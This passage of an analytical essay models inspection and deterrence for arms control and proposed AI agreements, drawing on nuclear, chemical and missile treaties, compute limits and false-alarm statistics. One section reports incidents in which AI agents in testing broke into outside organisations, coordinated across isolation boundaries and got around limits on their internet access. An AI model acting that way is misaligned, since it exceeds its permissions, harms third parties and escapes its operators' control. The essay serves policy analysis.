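The inspector in the model is also a single player, with one cost per visit (c) and one value for catching a violation (B). At the IAEA, a secretariat plans and carries out the visits, a Board of Governors judges whether a state has complied, and the member states that pay for the visits are also the ones inspected.

These bodies may value detection very differently. The inspector in the running example wants to visit when the probability of a violation exceeds c / (dB), which is 0.125. Suppose some states on the board trade heavily with the suspect, and catching it is worth 2 to them instead of 10. They will support a visit only if the probability exceeds 0.625, and may vote against punishment afterwards. In Allison's account, an agency tries above all to protect its staff and budget and to avoid disasters, so a secretariat might prefer many uneventful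 visits to one confrontation that could end its access to a country.

Inspectors who agree on the aim can still hinder each other. On 4 October 1962, American officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected that the Soviet Union was installing missiles. The plane that found the missiles flew ten days later. Allison attributes the delay mainly to a dispute over whether the CIA or the air force should supply the pilot, while the State Department pressed for a less risky method such as drones. An inspectorate that announces a visit rate of 0.5 can achieve less because of ordinary disputes like these.

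### Inside an AI developer

Several groups shape what a frontier AI developer does, and each can break an agreement in its own way. Executives approve the budget for a large training run. Research teams decide what to do with computers they already have. Contractors may prepare data or run tests without working closely with anyone who has read the agreement. The cloud host can see how much power and computing time a customer uses but may not know what for, and it earns more when the customer uses more. The home government can encourage a project, make it secret or restrict it. In 2026, for example, the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

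These layers do not share the loss in the same proportions as the gain. Shareholders pay a fine on the company, while a research team whose careers depend on results may bear almost none of it. The threshold that deters the chief executive could be far too low to deter the team. A cloud host that loses a customer but keeps its licence also has a small b. Penalising the individuals and contractors who take part would bring their shares of the loss closer to their shares of the gain, which a larger fine on the developer might not do.

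The unitary model suits a large violation better than a small one, such as a team exceeding a limit on one experiment. A secret training run that needs a whole data centre also needs money, electricity and staff, so it could hardly start without the executives' approval.

### Washington, Beijing and their dialogue

The two governments most likely to negotiate limits on frontier AI are internally divided too. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both, meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the power to make decisions, and decision-makers mostly cannot test the models.

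The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in Washington. It tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading companies, but it cannot license models or stop their release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but it mainly does intelligence and cyber operations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks. The Treasury leads the trade talks that led to the new AI dialogue with China, although it has little experience with AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary, classified process for testing companies' models before release.

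China's internet regulator, industry and science ministries, planning commission, foreign ministry, security services and army all have a stake in AI, and the Asia Society finds that no body has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. Some members of the country's network of AI safety research institutes have direct ties to the government. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Western researchers therefore wonder whether their Chinese co-authors are giving an independent view or an official one.

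The first official dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff represented the United States, and the department for North America and Oceania represented China's foreign ministry. Six months later the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration in Washington changed. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to a lack of institutions with both technical skill and authority over frontier models.

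In May 2026 the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Beijing and agreed to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no statement. After another summit in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, September 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange is due by November.

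Under an agreement on visit rates, these agencies on each side would have to estimate the detection probability and promise a penalty that the other side believed. At present, different people would do these two jobs, and in Washington many of them could lose their posts after the next election.

### Violations that nobody chose

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*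 (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

In a similar case, Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The company traced the breaches to tests that staff had configured wrongly, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run, and the company stopped the run.

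On the evidence published so far, no manager ordered any of this. The agents broke the companies' own rules, not an arms control agreement, but a similar failure could lead a developer to violate one. For example, an agent with access to a company's computers might start a training run larger than the agreement allows.

The model can include violations that the operator did not choose. Suppose one arises at a site with probability 0.05 in any month, whatever the operator intends. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the inspector finds it with probability 0.4. The probability that one arises and the inspector misses it is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. This probability does not depend on the loss L, so a larger penalty would not reduce it. Across 1,000 sites, an average of 50 such violations arise each month and the inspector misses 30 of them.

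A heavier penalty can even make matters worse. In the mixed equilibrium, raising the penalty L from 6 to 16 halves the visit rate to 0.25 and increases the number missed from 30 to 40.

An announced inspection rate of 0.51 was enough for full compliance in the basic model, but it does not prevent the 50 unchosen violations. If it deterred every deliberate violation, all the violations the inspector found would be unchosen. The rate also no longer deters deliberate violations if an accident brings the operator no gain but the full loss when the inspector finds it. An operator who tries to comply then expects to lose 0.05 × 0.408 × 6, or about 0.12 a month, while a deliberate violator expects to lose 0.08. Violating is therefore the better choice unless the inspector raises the visit rate to about 0.52.

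If the inspector excused accidents, every deliberate violator would claim to have had one. Xiao and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may struggle to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack. An inspector would face the same difficulty with a training run that the operator called a mistake.

Penalties still have some use, however, because the figure of 0.05 need not be fixed. Suppose the operator can reduce it to 0.01 by isolating its tests more carefully. At a visit rate of 0.5 and a loss of 6, this precaution saves the operator 0.04 × 0.4 × 6, or about 0.1 a month. At the same visit rate and a loss of 16, it saves about 0.26. If the precaution costs 0.2 a month, the operator will pay for it only under the heavier penalty. Heavier penalties can therefore reduce carelessness, provided that whoever controls the safety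 budget also expects to suffer the loss, but they don't help with failures that nobody foresaw.

### Whistleblowers, records and extra players

Violations are also harder to keep secret in a divided organisation. The West learned how large Biopreparat was from a man who ran one of its institutes, when no inspectors were visiting. If an insider reports a deliberate violation with probability 0.1 in a given month, independently of any visit, the inspector needs a visit rate of only about 0.42 to deter violations, instead of 0.5, because the chance of an insider report adds to the overall probability of detection.

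It would be unwise to count on much more than that without evidence. Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians, and its first major defector, Pasechnik, left more than 15 years after the convention. Even if the staff had averaged only 1,000, that is one major defection in 15,000 person-years of employment. An employee of an American AI company risks much less than Pasechnik did and can more easily find a journalist or a lawyer, so the rate should be higher there. But a whistleblower has to know about the violation. Secrecy within the organisation reduces the number of people who do, and handing more of the work to AI agents would also reduce it.

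Records also help detect violations that nobody chose, since an organisation may keep a trace of something no employee noticed. METR could count the messages between OpenAI's agents only because they were recorded. Some organisations also employ their own compliance checkers. In the 1980s the US Defense Department set up a legal unit to compare each proposed missile-defence test with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Chayes and Chayes say that the unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. Even if the unit restrained the programme, the Soviet Union had little reason to believe that it did. Inspectors of AI developers would similarly need the right to see logs and interview staff in private, and both would raise d more than an extra visit without such access.

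Modellers can answer the criticism more directly by adding players, since an inspection game can have more than two. A modeller could give the government, the developer and the cloud host separate payoffs and let the government decide how closely to supervise the other two. Such a model could show where a penalty would have most effect. But each new player adds a gain and a loss, the values that Avenhaus and Krieger found hardest to estimate. A model with the five layers of an AI developer would need ten of these values.

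## What counts as a violation

In an inspection game with any number of players, the detection probability, d, has meaning only if there is a yes-or-no fact for an inspection to discover. Some treaties come close to supplying such a fact, but under others the parties argue over what the evidence means.

### Nuclear material

IAEA inspectors look for missing nuclear material. They should be able to detect the loss of what the agency calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For uranium-235 it is 25 kilograms if the uranium is highly enriched (to 20 per cent or more) and 75 kilograms if it is less enriched and needs further processing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's figures allow for losses in manufacture.

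A significant quantity defines what d refers to, such as the probability that inspections reveal the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium. It is not an allowance, since a state that diverts 1 kilogram to a weapon also breaks its agreement. The definition goes out of date slowly because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. The agency has used much the same figures for decades, although critics have argued that a skilled designer needs less material.

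Even this case is less clear-cut than the model because measurements contain errors. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore rely on seals, cameras and frequent interim checks as well as the annual accounts.

### A missile with a disputed range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defines a cruise missile's range as the farthest it can fly in its standard design mode before its fuel runs out. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a banned range, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it violated the treaty. In January 2019 Russian officers showed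 the missile's launch container to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres.

An inspector cannot tell how far a missile can fly from its container. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then below 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. On Coats's account, the violation lay in combining two kinds of test, each of which might have looked lawful by itself.

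The United States relied on intelligence that it did not publish in full, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. NATO's members supported the American finding. Russia rejected it and accused the United States of its own violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. More visits to missile bases would have made little difference to the argument, since both sides agreed that the missile existed.

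### Chemicals and their purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to hold chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb. An inspector can measure how much chlorine a site holds but has to infer what it is for.

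The convention makes its general purpose criterion workable by listing chemicals that states must declare above certain quantities and make available for inspection. The lists are much easier to check than purposes, but they go out of date. They did not include Novichok nerve agents when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the convention's members added them only in 2019. The attack still broke the convention, because the criterion covers every toxic chemical, including those that nobody has invented yet. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice between a broad rule that lasts and a narrow one that inspectors can check.

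### Limits on training compute

Most proposals for AI start with a narrow rule that limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025, required developers to report training above 10^26. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both rules relied on figures that developers reported themselves.

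*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 took, and any further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

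Before a monitored run, the operator would show inspectors the training code and data. During the run, inspectors could measure the site's power use, heat and network traffic, and they could repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Ansari's survey rates 20 such methods on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. These six bear most directly on a training limit:

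| Method | What it could show | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | That a site is running a large computation | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Workload classification | Whether the chips are training a model | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if the operator tries to evade it |
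| Secure areas on a chip (trusted execution environments) | That the chip ran the approved code | Requires research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a declared run produced a given model | Requires research and development |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Requires research and development |

On-chip metering would come closest to measuring what the rule limits. Ansari cites one estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

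Other surveys reach similar conclusions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but that most of the methods in the survey need years of research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance by itself. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and states could probably circumvent these layers until research has made substantial progress. The others (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence) need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

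Compute limits also become outdated much faster than significant quantities. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates from 3 to 60. Barnett also co-authored the draft, so the two sources are not independent. If the factor is 3, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^22, the level at which monitoring starts, in a little over four years. If it is 60, the same drop will take just over one year.

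The largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. At a factor of 3 per year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single chip within three years. If the significant quantity for plutonium shrank as fast, it would drop from 8 kilograms to about 300 grams in the same period.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Compute limits were developed around pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces what worked. They get further capability during inference, when the finished model is run, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) finds that the European and American thresholds and the emerging British rules do not address inference. In one of the survey's examples,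 a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 FLOP in one that reasons at length.

The draft agreement counts reinforcement learning as training, which closes part of the gap. But much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary use to an outside observer. A developer could generate the attempts at one site, save the successful ones and train on them at another. The draft's definition of a training run does not settle whether the operations at the first site count towards the limit.

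The change in methods also weakens one way of telling training from inference. Training a large model normally requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network connections between groups of chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between devices, which makes it easier to spread over separate sites. A bandwidth limit that stops pre-training might therefore still allow some reinforcement learning.

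Barnett's partial reply is that if dangerous capabilities require a great deal of inference, the work may only be feasible on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors would still have to recognise it there. *Beyond Training* rates 20 methods for governing inference and finds commercial technology in use for 15, but judges none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mainly one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

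### Bans on research

The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would otherwise undo the compute limits. It defines restricted research mainly by its effects. Developers could not work on training methods that would significantly increase general capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation required, or on ways to train outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. This resembles the general purpose criterion, but it depends on effects instead of purposes. A technical body would classify topics as controlled or prohibited and maintain these classifications as the equivalent of the chemical lists.

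The effects of research are hard to predict. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Its inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to do machine translation. An inspector reading their proposal could reasonably have classed it as research on a particular application.

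Inspectors could interview researchers, follow their job changes and place auditors in organisations that do similar work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so it may be feasible to track the most important people. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme unnoticed. But interviews won't expose people who lie well, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research.

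The ban's lists of topics would need regular revision, which the technical body could do much faster than a conference of states. The larger problem is that tracking people becomes less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

One part of the draft gives inspectors a plain fact to check, because it allows monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list. An unlisted technique in the code is a violation, whatever its effects, and would also suggest that somebody had done prohibited research. This check works only for runs that the operator has declared.

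### Limits on capability and duties to test

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation goes into it, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Under a capability limit, inspectors could discover a violation only after the dangerous model exists, and other states could not confirm that deleting it had undone the violation. Somebody could keep a copy on an ordinary hard drive, since the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, total around one terabyte for the largest open models, as Barnett notes.

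A capability limit is less sensitive to better training algorithms because it applies to the result of training, not the method. But a model's score also depends on the instructions it receives and how long it may reason. Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test. A model that was under the limit in March could therefore exceed it in September without further training. The agreement would have to specify whether the model's owner had broken the rule, and from what date.

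A duty to run evaluations is easier to check, because the developer either ran the required tests before releasing a model or did not. An inspector must confirm that the developer tested the same model it later released and reported the real results. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a secure area of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved. They expect simple versions soon, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. The secure areas on the chips in Ansari's hardware survey also cannot yet cover work spread over many chips.

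It is harder to see when this duty has become outdated, because a developer can keep passing the required tests after they have stopped measuring the danger. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages. Baker and colleagues point out that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. An inspectorate could therefore report full compliance while the risk increased.

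### False alarms

When a visit yields uncertain evidence, the inspector is carrying out a statistical test. The test can miss a violation, with probability 1 − d, or raise a false alarm at a compliant site, with probability f. In the basic model, f is zero.

Unless the evidence improves, an inspector who reduces either false alarms or missed violations will get more of the other. Suppose that the error in a nuclear plant's plutonium accounts has a standard deviation of 3.2 kilograms. If the inspector raises an alarm whenever more than 5.3 kilograms appear to be missing, a loss of 8 kilograms will trigger it with probability 0.8, and a compliant plant will trigger it about 5 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 7.4 kilograms reduces false alarms to 1 per cent, but the probability of detecting the 8-kilogram loss falls to about 0.57.

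False alarms also change the payoffs. If a false finding costs the inspected party as much as a true one, L, then complying no longer pays zero but −pfL, and the deterrence threshold becomes

p = G / (d(G + L) − fL).

In the running example (G = 4, L = 6, d = 0.8), a false alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.52. With the stricter trigger, the threshold is about 0.71, because the lower chance of detection raises it much more than the reduction in false alarms lowers it. An inspector who wants to accuse fewer innocent parties and still deter violations therefore has to make more visits.

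The inspector's side loses too, since a false accusation damages its credibility and its relations with a state that kept its word. If each false alarm costs the inspector K, the violation probability in the mixed equilibrium becomes

q = (c + fK) / (dB + fK).

With a visit cost of c = 1, a value of B = 10 for catching a violation and K = 10, the probability of violation at which a visit becomes worth making rises from 0.125 to about 0.18. It rises because visits are now less attractive to the inspector.

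False alarms cause the most trouble when violations are rare. Suppose an inspectorate visits 200 sites, and 1 per cent of sites have a real violation. On average, it visits two violators and detects 1.6 of them. It also visits 198 compliant sites and, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, wrongly reports 9.9 of them. About one in seven of its findings (1.6 of 11.5) is real.

Successful deterrence therefore makes each finding less credible. If 12.5 per cent of the sites had violations, as in the basic model's mixed equilibrium, about seven findings in ten would be real. More visits do not raise the share of findings that are real, and they lead to more disputes. When deterrence succeeds, 400 visits would produce about 3 true findings and 20 false ones. The draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) a year in any one country, so the inspectorate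 could not follow up every finding that way if all 400 visits were in the same country.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical limits, led to a dispute of this kind. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government said that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the cap. It had estimated their size from ground tremors, but the rock under the main Soviet test site carried tremors better than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion seemed larger than an American one of the same size. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the Soviet record consistent with the limit.

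Nobody yet knows what value of f to use for AI. Ansari's hardware survey reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but only where operators had no reason to disguise their work. That accuracy figure also does not separate misses from false alarms. The survey found no published false alarm rate for detection by power use, although climate simulations and financial modelling can also draw a lot of power for long periods.

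A second examination helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 1.3 of the 1.6 true findings and only 0.5 of the 9.9 false ones, so more than 70% of confirmed findings would be real. But it would also lower the overall detection probability to 0.64, which raises the deterrence threshold to about 0.63. A second power reading at a site running a climate simulation would probably repeat the first mistake, whereas reading the code might correct it. Neither check would settle a disagreement about what the rule means. If two competent inspectors can look at the same research project and disagree about whether the agreement prohibits it, there is no agreed fact from which to calculate d or f.

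### Counting chips

Negotiators can avoid much of this problem by choosing a proxy that is easy to check. Under the draft agreement, a cluster above the 16-chip limit outside a declared facility is a violation, whatever its owner uses it for. Inspectors can count the chips and look at how they are connected. If such a proxy reduced the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and left d at 0.8, nearly nine in ten findings in the 200-visit example would be real.

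The draft treats purpose similarly. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove intent. Baker and colleagues mention another proxy, which is to count a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself. Inspectors know when they have been refused access to a site, even if they never learn what is inside.

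A proxy covers less than the rule it replaces, and averages understate the difference because the inspected party chooses how to cheat. Suppose that a large hidden cluster is worth 4 to a developer, and that the best use of small, permitted clusters for the same purpose is worth 1. Visits can deter the first but not the second, since inspectors who count the chips in a permitted cluster will find nothing wrong. The chip limit has still reduced the most that the developer can gain by evading the agreement's purpose from 4 to 1. (Chips at sites that inspectors do not know about are a separate problem.)

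The remaining gain grows as small clusters become more capable, so the limit has to come down over time. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. A treaty could instead set a schedule of reductions at signing. The parties would then have to agree on how fast algorithms will improve, and the lowest and highest estimates that Barnett cites differ by a factor of 20.

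## When the gain from covert AI development is unknown or unlimited

Counting chips can show whether a developer has broken a rule, but to deter violations, an inspector also needs to know what the developer would gain. The visit rate needed for deterrence, p = G / (d(G + L)), rises with the gain G. With a loss L of 6 and a detection probability d of 0.8, a gain of 4 requires a visit rate of 0.50. A gain of 16 requires a rate of 0.91, and a gain of 24 requires 1.00, or a visit every month.

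Above 24, no visit rate deters. Even a monthly visit misses the violation one time in five, and a 20 per cent chance of a large enough gain outweighs an 80 per cent chance of losing 6. In general, visits can deter only if

G < Ld / (1 − d).

The fraction d / (1 − d) is the odds that a visit succeeds, here 4 to 1, so the gain has to be less than four times the loss. Doubling L doubles this ceiling to 48. Better detection raises it faster, because the chance of a miss, 1 − d, is the denominator. If d rises from 0.8 to 0.9, misses halve and the ceiling rises from 24 to 54. If d is 0.95, the ceiling is 114.

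A second visit in the same month would raise the chance of detection to 96 per cent and the ceiling to 144, but only if the two visits' errors were independent.

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) shows what happens when some sites lie above the ceiling. In its model, each site has a maximum amount of inspection, and the inspected party can violate at no more than one site. If a violation at some site still pays even at maximum inspection, the inspected party violates there, however large the inspector's budget. Suppose that one site offers a gain of 30 and the others a gain of 4. With monthly visits, a violation at the first site still pays 30 − 0.8 × 36 = 1.2 on average. A visit rate of 0.35 instead of 0.5 is then enough to make the other sites no more attractive than the first. The inspector could spend what it saves on better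 equipment for the first site, where a higher d would help but more visits would not.

### Nuclear weapons in shipping containers

The best-known calculation in which the violator's gain is very large concerns terrorists who might ship a nuclear bomb to the United States. Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, used public data to assess whether inspectors must open every container. They concluded that inspectors probably must, but that partial inspection may be enough if the United States can credibly threaten the smuggler with severe retaliation.

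Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, estimate that a bomb that gets through does $3 trillion of damage and that the smuggler values the attack at the same sum. In their model, buying and shipping the bomb costs up to $1 billion. Retaliation costs the smuggler $2.98 trillion after a successful attack and either nothing or $50 billion after a foiled one.

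These figures fit the formula for the deterrence threshold. G is the value of the attack, minus the cost of the bomb and of any retaliation that follows a success. L is the cost of the bomb plus any retaliation that follows a failure. The overall chance of detection then has to exceed G / (G + L). With a bomb that costs 1 billion dollars, the results are:

| Retaliation | G (billion dollars) | L (billion dollars) | Chance of detection needed |
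|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,999 | 1 | 99.97% |
| Only after a foiled attempt | 2,999 | 51 | 98% |
| Only after a successful attack | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| After either | 19 | 51 | 27% |

If inspectors who open a container holding a bomb find it only half the time, they must open 54 per cent of all containers to meet the requirement in the last row. They could not meet the requirements in the other three rows even by opening every container.

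The low figure of 27 per cent comes from subtracting one very uncertain number from another of nearly the same size. If retaliation after a successful attack cost the smuggler 2.5 trillion dollars instead of 2.98 trillion, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would be 91 per cent. If it cost more than 3 trillion, the threat would deter without any inspections. The estimates for both the damage and the retaliation run from 500 billion to 10 trillion. Haphuriwat and colleagues report that their conclusions hold up when they vary the parameters. That is plausible for their general point that the threat of retaliation matters at least as much as the share of containers opened, but the specific percentages are not reliable.

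The model also assumes that a terrorist group weighs destruction against its own losses on a single scale, that investigators can trace a bomb to the smuggler or its supplier, and that the United States will retaliate as threatened. Shan and Zhuang relax the last assumption. In all the cases they plot, inspectors have to open every container when the smuggler does not believe the United States would retaliate after a successful attack.

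Retaliation after successful smuggling reduces the smuggler's gain, G, even when the inspectors find nothing. A country that used covert frontier AI development to become far stronger than its rivals would be much harder to punish afterwards than a terrorist group. The threat of retaliation, which provides most of the deterrence in the container model, might therefore be missing.

### The argument from a decisive advantage

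Some people expect the prize for advanced AI to be so large that the ceiling hardly matters. Their view suggests a general argument against relying on inspections:

1. The first country to build sufficiently advanced AI may gain a lasting, decisive advantage over all the others.
2. No finite penalty outweighs such an advantage.
3. Visits therefore cannot deter a country that might win it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world".

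*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the prevailing view as being that a pause on superintelligence would go against a state's own interest. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) for the claim that each state would have a reason to defect even from a pause that left both better off. It also cites James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote in October 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". His objection has less force against a mutual pause with inspections, since the inspections are meant to keep either side from having to stop alone.

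Others doubt the first premise. Roussel and colleagues say that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises important challenges to the idea that the winner of a race would get a decisive advantage. Dung is also one of Roussel's co-authors, so the two sources are not independent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the possibility of dominance seriously but expect rivals to sabotage any state that came close to it, using cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centres.

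The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial comparison. It gave the United States an enormous military advantage but did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. People who expect AI to be different usually argue that advanced systems will speed up AI research itself, so that a small lead grows instead of shrinking. They may be right, but an inspectorate cannot check this forecast in advance.

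### What a covert project can expect to win

Even if the prize is as large as Bostrom's definition implies, G is smaller, because G is the violator's expected gain from a violation that inspectors miss. The project may fail, and a hidden project is especially likely to, since it has to stay small enough to hide and cannot recruit openly. Its builders may be unable to control the system they build. Rivals may also respond once they see what the new system can do, even if inspectors never found the project.

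Suppose that the prize is worth 100, and take these considerations one after another, keeping L at 6 and d at 0.8:

| Assumption added | G | Visit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| The project is certain to succeed | 100 | None is enough |
| It succeeds with probability 0.3 | 30 | None is enough |
| In 15 per cent of successes the system escapes control and does harm of 100 to its builder | 21 | 0.97 |
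| Rivals' reactions halve the value of a system that stays under control | 8.25 | 0.72 |

These numbers are invented. A government that was twice as confident of success would have twice the gain in the last row, 16.5, and deterring it would require a visit rate of 0.92. But the example shows that a prize of 100 does not by itself make a country impossible to deter.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the system, in which case both states lose C. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys in which AI researchers estimated the odds of very bad outcomes. Earlier models of AI races treated loss of control as no worse than losing to the rival. Roussel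 and colleagues let C be larger, since human extinction would be worse for a state than losing the race.

Their formulas can be applied to two equally capable states, with the whole prize going to the winner and the lower of the two plotted levels of technological uncertainty. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well once C exceeds about 1.6. If its rival races, pausing is better only when C exceeds about 8.9. Either reducing the winner's advantage by 30 per cent or doubling the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence roughly halves the 1.6 threshold. Putting the risk of losing control at 5 per cent instead of 15 would raise it to about 2.9.

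A state's willingness to pause also depends on whether it is ahead. If the stronger state would win 73 per cent of the time when both pause, it prefers to join a mutual pause once C exceeds about 0.4, while the weaker state does so only once C exceeds about 2.8. The state that is behind has more to gain from cheating, so a visit rate that deters the leader may be too low to deter its rival.

Between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states would both keep a pause if each were confident that the other was keeping it, and would both race otherwise. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms in a similar position. When the shared risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they also cannot monitor one another well, the result is a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the others will give up first. Inspections can help such parties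 even if they would not deter a determined cheater, because a party that wants to comply learns that it is not the only one.

All this depends on governments taking the danger seriously. Roussel and colleagues argue that they increasingly do, citing open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. The evidence about governments is weaker than the evidence about public opinion. One of their examples, the American executive order of 2023, lasted only until 2025. Their article is also a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

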